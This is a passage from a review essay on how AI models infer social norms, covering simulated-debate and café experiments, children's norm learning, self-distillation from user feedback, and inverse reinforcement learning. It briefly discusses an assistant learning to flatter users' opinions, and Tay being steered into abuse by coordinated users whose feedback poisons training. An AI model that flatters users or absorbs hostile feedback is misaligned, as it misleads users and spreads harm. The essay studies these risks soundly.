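In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. Everyone might have to include a lightning-bolt symbol, for instance, while one agent also liked to use stars and another liked the invented word "velmish". A competent newcomer should adopt the lightning bolt and ignore the rest. Over-imitation is copying behaviour that no norm or goal requires.

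The newcomers over-imitated a great deal, and the aids that were better at following the rule also copied more of the habits. Many aids copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use refusals, copied somewhat less but had the same problem. In one case, Theory of Mind correctly identified the lightning bolt as a requirement, but it also listed the star, "velmish" and the ordinary word "side", and invented a function for each, such as stars for secondary points. In another case, the rule was to include a star, but Contrastive inferred that every message must contain "velmish".

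This result counts less against Direct Edit than it seems to, because the model is instructed to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns observed", which amounts to a request to copy everything. In Contrastive and Theory of Mind, the model is instructed to give the smallest rule that explains the evidence, so errors there are better evidence of whether models can separate a rule from a habit.

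Wynn and colleagues also made copying a disadvantage. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its aid about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits. These included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and presenting the reasoning as a historical timeline. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of aid and model, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the star. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model.

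The researchers conclude that the models kept copying even when it lowered their scores, because scores dropped most for the aids and models that had shown the most copying before. This seems likely, but the evidence is indirect. Sonnets and timelines also make past debates longer and more confusing, which could lower scores even if the newcomer copied none of them.

### Are children more selective?

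Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also over-imitate. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that this behaviour starts between the ages of 18 months and three years and increases through childhood and into adulthood. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a typical experiment, in which an adult performs a pointless action and then a useful one that produces a reward. Most children copy both. If a puppet then takes a turn and leaves out the pointless action, children often tell it that it has made a mistake, apparently because they see the action as part of how everyone should do the task.

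Research cited by Wynn and colleagues found that children copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by doing so. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both children and adults copied irrelevant actions at high rates when they didn't know they were in an experiment. The paper describes this result as consistent with fairly indiscriminate copying, and discusses one theory in which people copy everything at first and later drop what proves unnecessary.

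*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that 62% of children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and that older children did so more. Children who had copied an action rated it afterwards as more irrational than those who hadn't. Children can evidently know that an action is irrational and copy it anyway, so copying alone doesn't show that a learner has misunderstood what the action is for.

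The human standard is therefore less clear than a contrast between selective children and indiscriminate machines suggests. For a closer comparison, researchers could adapt the puppet test by showing a model one agent that leaves out the star and another that leaves out "velmish", then asking whether either has done something wrong. A model that copied both features but objected only to the missing star would have distinguished the norm from the habit, even though its own messages didn't show this.

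### Learning from one's own mistakes and other people's

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested stronger models on rules about movement. The two studies share two authors, including Gillian Hadfield, and both treat a norm as a rule that the community enforces. In *NormGym*, a newcomer moves around a grid representing a café, with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone. Agents might have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or fill the seats from left to right.

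Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to all agents then appears on it for one step. Simple programs control the other agents, and one ignores the norm, so there are usually breaches to observe. At each of 200 steps, the model being tested chooses a move and updates a written guess at the norm. It then keeps its final guess for six short tests, three in the café and three in a different layout. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that taking the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a breach.

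| Participant | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to infer the norm. The small open models scored 4% at most. Scores also varied widely between types of norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.7% of the café tests about queueing, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 20.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about sharing out seats, doors and space, scoring 48.5% to Claude Opus 5's 30.3%.

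The human figure of 88% is based on only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. Li and colleagues reported the best result because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. A typical person might do much worse, so the table doesn't show that people are better at this than Claude Opus 5.

The researchers also trained simple programs from scratch using only rewards and penalties, but this worked poorly. With a separate program for each norm and a million steps of practice, the better of two designs reached a joint success rate of 12.7%. The penalty for breaking a norm was twice the reward for reaching a goal, and the programs often learned to avoid penalties by standing still, waiting on about 55% of their steps. Without the penalties, they reached nearly all of their goals in the café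 but usually broke the norm.

The language models' written guesses about the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after other agents behaved acceptably. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay away from members of other groups. Every breach in NormGym brings a red cross, so a single unpunished move that contradicted this guess should have been enough to rule it out. The model observed 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96, but it changed its guess only after receiving a penalty itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

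More time didn't correct this. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and seeing the crosses.

Li and colleagues then tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the missing skill. They trained it on 33 of the norms and kept 17 for testing. The most successful training combined choosing permissible moves with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. On the unfamiliar norms, the model's accuracy at these judgements rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. In the full simulation, its joint success rate rose only from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests). Training on judgements alone did not improve joint success.

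The trained model could therefore judge a move much better when asked, but it didn't use this ability to work out a norm. Its written guesses still barely changed in response to what the other agents did. A larger model might gain more, since this one started with no successes to build on.

### Do models copy everything?

Li and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant habit would mislead GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one, it took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

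This result shows that a strong model can ignore a habit when the evidence for the real norm is clear enough, which seems to contradict the indiscriminate copying in the debates. But the eight norms were chosen because the model had already solved them without the distraction, so they probably include the easiest norms for it. The result is weak evidence about the norms that GPT-5.6 Sol found difficult, where a misleading habit would probably do more harm.

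Other data from the same study look more like over-imitation. When Li and colleagues divided each model's final guess into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described how agents had to queue, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including those from its own guesses, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The test penalises only breaches and missed goals, so a model can get the top score despite such additions. For example, if a newcomer avoids a harmless corner of the café, that doesn't lower its score unless the corner is on its way.

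Several differences between the studies could explain why one found so much more copying. The debates used smaller models, and in NormGym small models learned almost nothing. Copying is also easier in the debates, because language models are very good at continuing a pattern in text, and an aid that edits text can insert "velmish" without having learned why anyone says it. A model in the café sees other agents' positions but has to choose its own route, so it has less to copy directly. Finally, a red cross marks a particular move as it happens, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a 200-word message.

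Both sets of failures still suggest that the models make too little use of harmless exceptions. In the debates, one agent's messages often lacked the other agent's habit, and the two went on sharing their reasoning. The aids mostly failed to use this good evidence that the habit was optional. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its guess through 173 harmless exceptions. Such exceptions lower belief in a false rule in the Bayesian calculation, but the models seem to respond mainly to prominent events, such as a repeated symbol or a penalty they received themselves.

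Stronger models have appeared since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their scores don't show the limit of what AI can do. Neither study used recorded human dialogue. The agents were programs, each community enforced its rule perfectly, and the rules never changed. Human conversation is harder to learn from because people let many breaches pass, but it also offers clues that the simulations left out. For example, "Could you take that outside?" identifies the offence, which a red cross or a refusal to answer doesn't.

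### What a learner can't try with a recording

The newcomers in both simulations could experiment, which gave them a great advantage over a model that studies recordings. A newcomer unsure whether it needs both the star and "velmish" can leave out "velmish" and see whether the others still answer. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the group would have sanctioned a message without a given feature. A model can't test this on a recording, because it can't change what was said and see how the group responds.

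A recording contains only other people's behaviour and its consequences, which is the kind of evidence the models in NormGym learned least from. If the same is true of conversation, thousands of hours of well-behaved talk would do little to correct a wrong guess about a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had the opposite problem. It readily inferred norms from good behaviour, and many of them were false. More recordings of the same kind would probably not fix either problem.

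The nearest substitute for an experiment is to search the recordings for exceptions. To find out whether readers must wear headphones, a developer could look for readers without them and check whether anyone reacted. To test the phone rule, the developer would look for calls, including those nobody objected to. This requires a program that can recognise when somebody breaks a possible rule, and the language models in Pujari and Goldwasser's study did this badly.

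Silence is also harder to interpret in a recording than in a simulation. Suppose readers object to half of all calls, but mostly with a look, so a transcript shows an objection to only one forbidden call in ten. Ten calls with no recorded objection would then lower a learner's belief in the norm only from 0.9 to about 0.79. A learner in the room who saw no objecting looks either would be right to drop to 0.01. Video would help detect the looks, but not sanctions that come later.

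A developer could also have a language model propose rules and a separate program tally the evidence for and against each one. The program would lower the probability it assigned to a false rule each time someone went against it and nobody objected, even if the event seemed unremarkable. The calculation would still need estimates of how often people object to a breach and how often they would behave the same way without a rule. A language model could supply rough estimates from its general knowledge, but that knowledge might not include the fact that this particular library's walls block the phone signal.

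An AI system can experiment to some extent in its own conversations, because users react to what it says. An assistant could drop a formal greeting and see whether the user seems offended. It would learn something from the reaction, as the models in NormGym did from their own penalties, but these experiments would sometimes offend people.

Habits that everyone shares are the hardest to classify from recordings alone. If every reader in every recording wears headphones, the recordings can't show how people react to someone who doesn't, and the developer would have to ask the readers whether they would mind.

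## Learning a norm from a single exchange

Young children often infer a norm before they have the evidence from several people that a careful learner would want. Sometimes they infer it from one action by one stranger, and then object when somebody else acts differently.

### Children who saw one action

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds in a German city. In the first, a child watched an adult take an object and a simple tool out of a bag, laugh in surprise, and do something with no obvious purpose, such as pushing the object forward with a piece of wood. The child then had a turn. A puppet that had been "asleep" throughout came back and moved the object differently, for instance by laying the wood on top of it first. Both methods had much the same result, so the puppet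 hadn't failed at anything.

Each child did four such tasks, and the researchers counted how many times the child protested. Protests included saying "You should not do it this way!" or "Not like this!", showing the puppet the original action, and telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. A third of the children had seen the adult make eye contact, say "Look!" and demonstrate the action to them. Another third had seen a stranger at the next table do it deliberately without paying them any attention. The rest had seen the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!"

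The second experiment removed anything that might suggest a right way to use the objects. An adult found some junk on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell and a crumpled sandwich wrapper, and put it in a rubbish bag. The demonstrations then used things from that bag.

| What the child saw | Mean protests out of four, objects from the adult's bag | Mean protests out of four, junk |
|---|---|---|
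| An action taught to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A deliberate action by a stranger | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| The same action by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after the deliberate actions, whether or not the adult was teaching, than after the accidental one. Teaching made no statistically reliable difference. The study is the best-known evidence that people can learn a norm from one example, but the adult had apparently made the action up on the spot, so there was no norm to learn and the children who protested were enforcing a rule they had invented.

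Even after direct teaching, children protested in only about 39% of the tasks, perhaps because some were shy. A remark like "He does it differently!" also counts as a protest, though a child who says it isn't quite claiming that the puppet did anything wrong. Schmidt and colleagues don't think children treat every deliberate action as a rule. In these tasks the action seemed to be done for its own sake, which may have made it look like a ritual or a game.

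Some of the abilities this requires may develop much earlier. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024), 11-month-olds watched cartoons in which two characters did the same thing, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then either copied them or did something else, and the pair either welcomed it or turned away angrily. The infants' pupils widened more, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character that had copied them or welcomed one that hadn't. Two demonstrations were therefore enough to create an expectation about how the pair would react. But this result comes from 29 infants, and their looking times showed no such effect. The infants may also have expected the reaction without any sense that the third character ought to conform.

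Older children can limit what they learn to one place. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood, with a different behaviour in each of its 11 scenes. Half the children saw people clean up graffiti and return dropped money, while the other half saw the same people spray graffiti and pocket the money. The second group expected the residents to behave worse, even for behaviours the slideshow hadn't included, such as recycling.

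The children also had 13 quarters to divide between themselves and a child from the new neighbourhood. Those who had seen the bad version typically gave away five, compared with six in the other group. Their own views of what is acceptable didn't change, and the new neighbourhood's norms didn't predict how much they helped the researchers afterwards. They had learned a descriptive norm and applied it only to the new neighbourhood. Schroeder and colleagues can't rule out that some children gave less to punish the residents, or because they saw the residents as outsiders.

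### What makes one example enough

A single action is compatible with many rules and with no rule at all. The adult who pushes a snail shell with a piece of wood might be showing how people do it, how she likes to do it, or nothing in particular. A child who infers a norm from this must, in effect, give the norm such a high prior probability that one observation is enough.

The children treated the action as a rule when it looked intentional, but mostly let the puppet do as it liked when the same movement looked accidental. They also assumed that the rule was general, since they applied it to a puppet that hadn't been watching and had agreed to nothing. The older children in Boston assumed that the behaviour of a few residents was a guide to everyone in that neighbourhood, but not to people elsewhere.

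A learner needs the same assumptions to get a norm from "Could you take that outside?" It has to assume that the stranger means it, that the objection covers other calls and other noise, and that the stranger is speaking for the room's users. A language model can infer all of this from what it already knows about libraries. It would have much more trouble with an office where, for no obvious reason, nobody may put a cup on the windowsill.

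When models face unfamiliar norms, they seem to infer too little from what they observe, whereas the children inferred too much. The models that Li and colleagues tested in their simulated café hardly improved their guesses after watching others behave acceptably, but three-year-olds inferred a rule from one harmless act. The children's mistakes do little harm because the people around them soon correct them. An AI system that picked up a false norm from one user could repeat it to many others before anybody noticed.

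### Corrections that last for one conversation

A model can respond to a correction immediately through in-context learning. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to draft a message to the department's director, David Miller, and the draft begins "Good morning, David". The clerk replies, "Nobody here uses first names with the director." The next draft will almost certainly say "Director Miller".

Few sanctions are that clear. Jacniacki and Bilski put models in simulated group chats where the other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke, and reacted when the model broke it. They checked whether the model backed down within three turns by apologising, retracting what it had said or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7% and Mistral Medium 3.1 57.6%. Models backed down after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4%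 of mocking imitations, so they probably missed some of the sarcasm.

A model can back down and apologise, then do the same thing again, so Jacniacki and Bilski also tested whether models that had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach went on to break it less often. This was true of Claude (a correlation of −0.33) and Gemini (−0.24), but the four open-weight models showed no clear relationship. One of them, Gemma 3, still backed down 71.9% of the time, so backing down is poor evidence that a model has worked out what it did wrong.

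Because the weights stay the same, the correction outlasts the conversation only if software saves it. Saving the whole exchange may not be enough, as Wynn and colleagues found with the newcomer's record of past debates. A written conclusion can work better, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in the café simulation, but its usefulness depends on its wording. The note "Staff in this department address the director by title" would not make the clerk's birthday messages stiff, as "The user prefers formal greetings" would.

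### How a reply can change the weights

To make a correction last without a note, a developer has to train the model on it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The method relies on models often being good at using a correction once they have seen it.

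The method starts with a conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. Software shows the model the conversation again, this time with the user's later message added as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how probable each word of its old answer would have been if it had known what the user was going to say. The score for word i is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

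where π is the probability the model gives the word and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the words before it. Training makes words with positive scores likelier and words with negative scores rarer.

In the clerk's case, suppose the model originally gave "David" a probability of 0.60 after "Good morning", and that the probability falls to 0.05 when the model is also shown the clerk's objection. The score is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes "David" less likely in this position. The probability of "Good" might rise from 0.90 to 0.92, for a score of only 0.02, so training barely changes it. Training therefore mostly affects the word that prompted the objection, even though no one marked that word. The score sets the direction and strength of the update, but one small update would not lower the probability of "David" to 0.05.

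Unlike plain imitation learning, this method uses the rebuke to change how training treats the words that provoked it. In principle, a developer could apply it to recordings of people, using the rebuke from the stranger in the library to lower the probability of "Hello, yes, I can talk". Kleine Buening and colleagues used only conversations with AI, but older OpenAI models had written the AI's answers, so the models being trained were already learning from reactions to another model's words.

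They trained four small open models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations, taken from a part of WildChat selected for containing feedback. These are the results for two of the models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
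| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on everything, while the smaller one got worse at hard mathematics and coding. When the researchers used a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected part, the larger model also got worse on those problems, falling from 14.0 to 13.4, and improved less elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best with models that reliably understand what users mean. That seems right, and it implies that a model that misses a user's sarcasm will learn the wrong thing from it.

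The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B simply to copy the recorded answers, and its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. This isn't surprising, since weaker models had written some of the answers and an earlier analysis had found users dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. But it shows that most of the useful information was in the users' reactions.

Learning one person's tastes took less data. In a separate experiment, a model simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. Fifty exchanges is very little data for machine learning, but still far more than one. The same model simulated the user and acted as the judge, so real people might be harder to learn from.

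### Rewriting the answer, or writing down a guess

Researchers at Meta had already tried a more roundabout approach in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were repeat attempts at a request that included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. In their first method, a model uses the feedback to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer. Training with direct preference optimisation then favours the rewrite over the original. In their second method, for requests that drew no feedback, the model writes 64 answers, and a scoring program picks the best and worst for that user based on a summary of the user's past conversations.

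Ten people compared answers from the retrained models with the original model's, and preferred the retrained model's answers 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second. The first method depended heavily on filtering out rewrites that a scoring program rated no better than the original. Without the filter, the gain on real users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, so raw corrections evidently contain a lot of noise. But a filter like this could also discard a correction that enforces a strange local norm, because the scoring program might rate the corrected answer lower.

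*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit step to self-distillation, in which a system called HypReflect writes guesses about the user in ordinary language and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5. HypReflect makes a separate set of guesses for each stretch of conversation, then compares the sets, merges guesses that agree and drops guesses that later evidence contradicts. The model receives the surviving guesses both when it answers and when it re-scores its answer.

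One of their tests was to predict which flight a user would choose, given up to 25 interactions with that user. Three small models averaged about 41% accuracy without training and about 71% with HypReflect. Plain self-distillation came within two points of HypReflect for every model, so most of the gain came from the training and not from the guesses. Still, giving the guesses to untrained copies of the models raised average accuracy to about 52%. A person can also read and correct a guess such as "prefers shorter flights", which is much harder to do with a change in the weights.

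### Why none of this yet shows a norm

None of these three studies shows a model learning a norm from one exchange. They all used many exchanges, and the models mostly learned what users like in an answer. Jin and colleagues list social norms among the things AI should learn from interaction, but their tests covered personalisation, following instructions and reasoning.

The mathematics of self-distillation also leads towards preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score for a whole answer is

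log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is how much this particular user values the answer and Z is a normalising term. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever satisfies the person who is replying. A norm can require something that this person dislikes. If the clerk hated formality and complained about every "Director Miller", the method would train the model to break the department's norm, and by its own measure it would be succeeding.

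In the simulated café, GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to learning a norm from a single exchange when it revised its guess about an enforced rule after one penalty. But this changed only its written guess, not its weights.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by inventing an office with an arbitrary rule, letting a colleague correct the model once, updating the weights, and opening a new conversation that doesn't mention the rule. The model should follow the rule in new situations at that office and ignore it at other offices. It should also be able to tell a user who finds the rule silly that colleagues will still expect it. Comparing the model with a second copy that has a saved note instead of new weights would show whether the training had added anything.

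### Lessons that spread too far or not far enough

In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then wants it in "a formal, professional tone". Informal words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" get strongly negative scores. The researchers expect the model to write later work emails more formally as a result. But the scores don't specify where the lesson applies, and the model uses the same weights to write messages to friends. Training on narrow examples can change a model's behaviour broadly, and the researchers didn't test whether casual messages also became stiffer.

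A correction can also have too little effect. The models in the group chats often kept using first names even when everyone else used titles, and one small update to the weights may not overcome a habit that strong. If a developer makes the updates larger so that one correction is enough, mistaken or malicious corrections will also do more damage.

The most common mistake is probably to treat one person's taste as a group's norm, because a single exchange usually contains only one person's reaction. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, informative ones. A complaint that an answer is too long is therefore weak evidence of what the next user wants. Pooling everyone's complaints would show what most users prefer, which is still not a norm.

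A system in a live conversation can ask, "Does everyone here do it that way, or is it your own preference?" It would have an answer in a few seconds, whereas a recording might never reveal one. None of the three training methods includes such a question, although HypReflect's confidence ratings could help the system decide when to ask it.

Hwang and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a system treats a user's approval as a reason to agree with the user's opinions. If a user reacts warmly whenever the assistant calls their boss unreasonable, the assistant may, over time, learn to say so whatever the boss has done.

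### Forgetting, and keeping two norms at once

What a model learns from new exchanges can erase what it learned from earlier ones. In one test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another, a model was taught three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 exchanges, and it kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

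A learner should make that reversal when a norm changes, but not when the clerk has only moved to an office where everyone uses first names, because the old norm still holds in the old office. A person who works in both places keeps both rules and switches between them, as the children in Boston did with their two neighbourhoods. The experiment didn't test whether a model can keep both rules and switch between them after its weights have changed.

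Written guesses can suffer from the same problem. Hwang and colleagues found that when a model revised a single summary after each stretch of conversation, errors built up and recent events could overwrite earlier conclusions that were still correct. Comparing several separate sets of guesses made the results more reliable. For norms, each guess would also need a label for the community it came from, so that the system could add a new office's rule without replacing the old office's.

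### Tay and hostile teachers

The best-known failure of learning from conversation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was designed to sound like a young American woman. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. Within hours of its launch, Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

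Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to make Tay respond inappropriately. Peter Lee, its head of research, said the company was "deeply sorry" for the offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay at first repeated offensive material and later generated its own. Repeating a sentence requires no learning, so only the later posts could show that Tay had learned anything from its users.

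Tay was fitting in well by the standards of the people who organised the abuse, and a system with more normative competence might have fitted in even faster. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that models better at inferring a group's norms could also become more likely to copy toxic behaviour that the group rewards.

Several things have changed since 2016. Developers now typically discard the information in users' replies instead of training on it immediately, so a hostile user mostly affects their own conversation. Developers who train on replies can filter them first, as Meta's researchers did. Self-distillation also has some built-in protection against irrelevant messages. If a user responds to a draft email with "What is 27*4?", the scores stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing, much as the three-year-olds mostly disregarded an accident.

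However, hostile feedback is usually relevant to the answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself distinguish it from honest feedback. Any protection comes from the model's existing character. If a user complains that an answer should have included a racial slur, a well-trained model that re-scores its answer with the complaint in the prompt should still find the original wording about as probable as before, so the scores would be small. But the scores are computed with the same weights that the feedback updates, so a user who repeatedly shifted them slightly could make each later shift easier. The researchers suggest adding written principles to the prompt used for re-scoring, but they haven't tested this.

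A developer could also wait until several people had given the same correction before training on it. That would help with one eccentric user, but it wouldn't have worked for Tay, because many users taught it the same things. To reject what they taught, a system would need some standard for judging a correction other than how many people give it.

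## Inferring the values behind the norms

When people reject a norm that everyone around them follows, they usually appeal to a value such as fairness or respect. A system that knew which values its norms serve might be able to use those values to reject lessons like the ones Tay learned.

### Where norms run out

Anyone following norms also needs to understand the values behind them, even when nobody is hostile, because norms conflict and leave gaps. Suppose the clerk notices, minutes before a speech, that the director's slides misspell a client's name. One office norm forbids junior staff to correct the director in front of others, and another forbids letting a colleague walk into an embarrassment. The norms alone don't settle which should take priority. A clerk who thinks about the respect behind both will probably pass the director a note.

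In their 2026 agenda for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover this, and no one could write instructions that cover every such case. People usually fill these gaps with outside norms and laws, but those are general and have gaps too.

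A norm can also be clear, popular and wrong, as when shops refused to serve customers because of their race. Those who fought that norm appealed to the value of equality to overrule it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed. A reward function can also guide conduct in situations that nobody recorded, which is an advantage over imitation. An imitator would need a recorded example to know what to do about a crying baby in a library, but a system that had inferred that readers want to avoid disturbing each other could work it out.

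Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if someone always picks A from the options A, B and C, an observer learns nothing about whether they prefer B to C. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choices. Watching the same agent in more varied situations can reduce the rest, provided the agent always does what is best by its own standards.

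People often don't choose the option they value most. Researchers therefore commonly use the formula from the orchard simulation with an added factor β, in which a person makes choice c with probability proportional to exp(β U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to value the result. At β = 0 the choices are random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the best option. This allows for random errors, but many human errors are systematic.

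### The guest who says "I love it"

A guest unwraps an ugly vase and tells the host who chose it, "I love it." The guest may value kindness above honesty, may value honesty more but give in to pressure because the host is watching, or may only be saying what people usually say when they open presents. Some invented numbers can make the difference exact. The guest is choosing between "I love it", which serves kindness, and a frank answer, which serves honesty.

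| Explanation | Value of kindness | Value of honesty | How the guest chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 2 | 1 | Picks the higher value |
| Pressure | 1 | 2 | Adds 3 to the kind answer if the host is watching, then picks the higher total |
| Script | 0 | 0 | Always says "I love it" on opening a present |

All three explanations predict the same words, so Bayes' rule leaves a learner's initial probabilities of, say, 50%, 30% and 20% unchanged, however many such recordings it processes. A learner that assumes people choose what they value most will always infer kindness.

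The difference matters when the guest later writes a dull wedding toast and asks an assistant for frank advice. An assistant that had inferred that the guest values kindness over honesty might offer mostly praise. One that had inferred that the guest values honesty but was under pressure would list the faults, and one that had treated the guest's words as a social script would learn nothing from the vase. Applying the guest's ranking to the toast also assumes that the guest wants to be treated as they treat others.

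### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The person's behaviour is π = p(R), where π specifies what they would do in every situation. The learner is given π and has to recover R.

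For any behaviour π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function, because a planner could produce π whatever the reward function is. Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out anything they might want.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, because the theorem holds even for a learner that knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Suppose the guest writes a thank-you note at home a week later and praises the vase again. Kindness then seems a better explanation than pressure, but the guest may feel pressure when writing notes too. Each new observation rules out some kinds of pressure but leaves others possible.

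A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to produce the behaviour as well, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

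- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A believable explanation is longer because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations are longer, but they don't prove this part of the result.

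Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person has the reverse goal and pursues it as badly as possible. The second program is barely longer than the first. Under the second explanation, the guest wants to hurt the host but reliably picks the least hurtful words available.

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. Their paper also cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A developer who builds assumptions about human error into an AI system could therefore impose one culture's view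 of people on recordings from another.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

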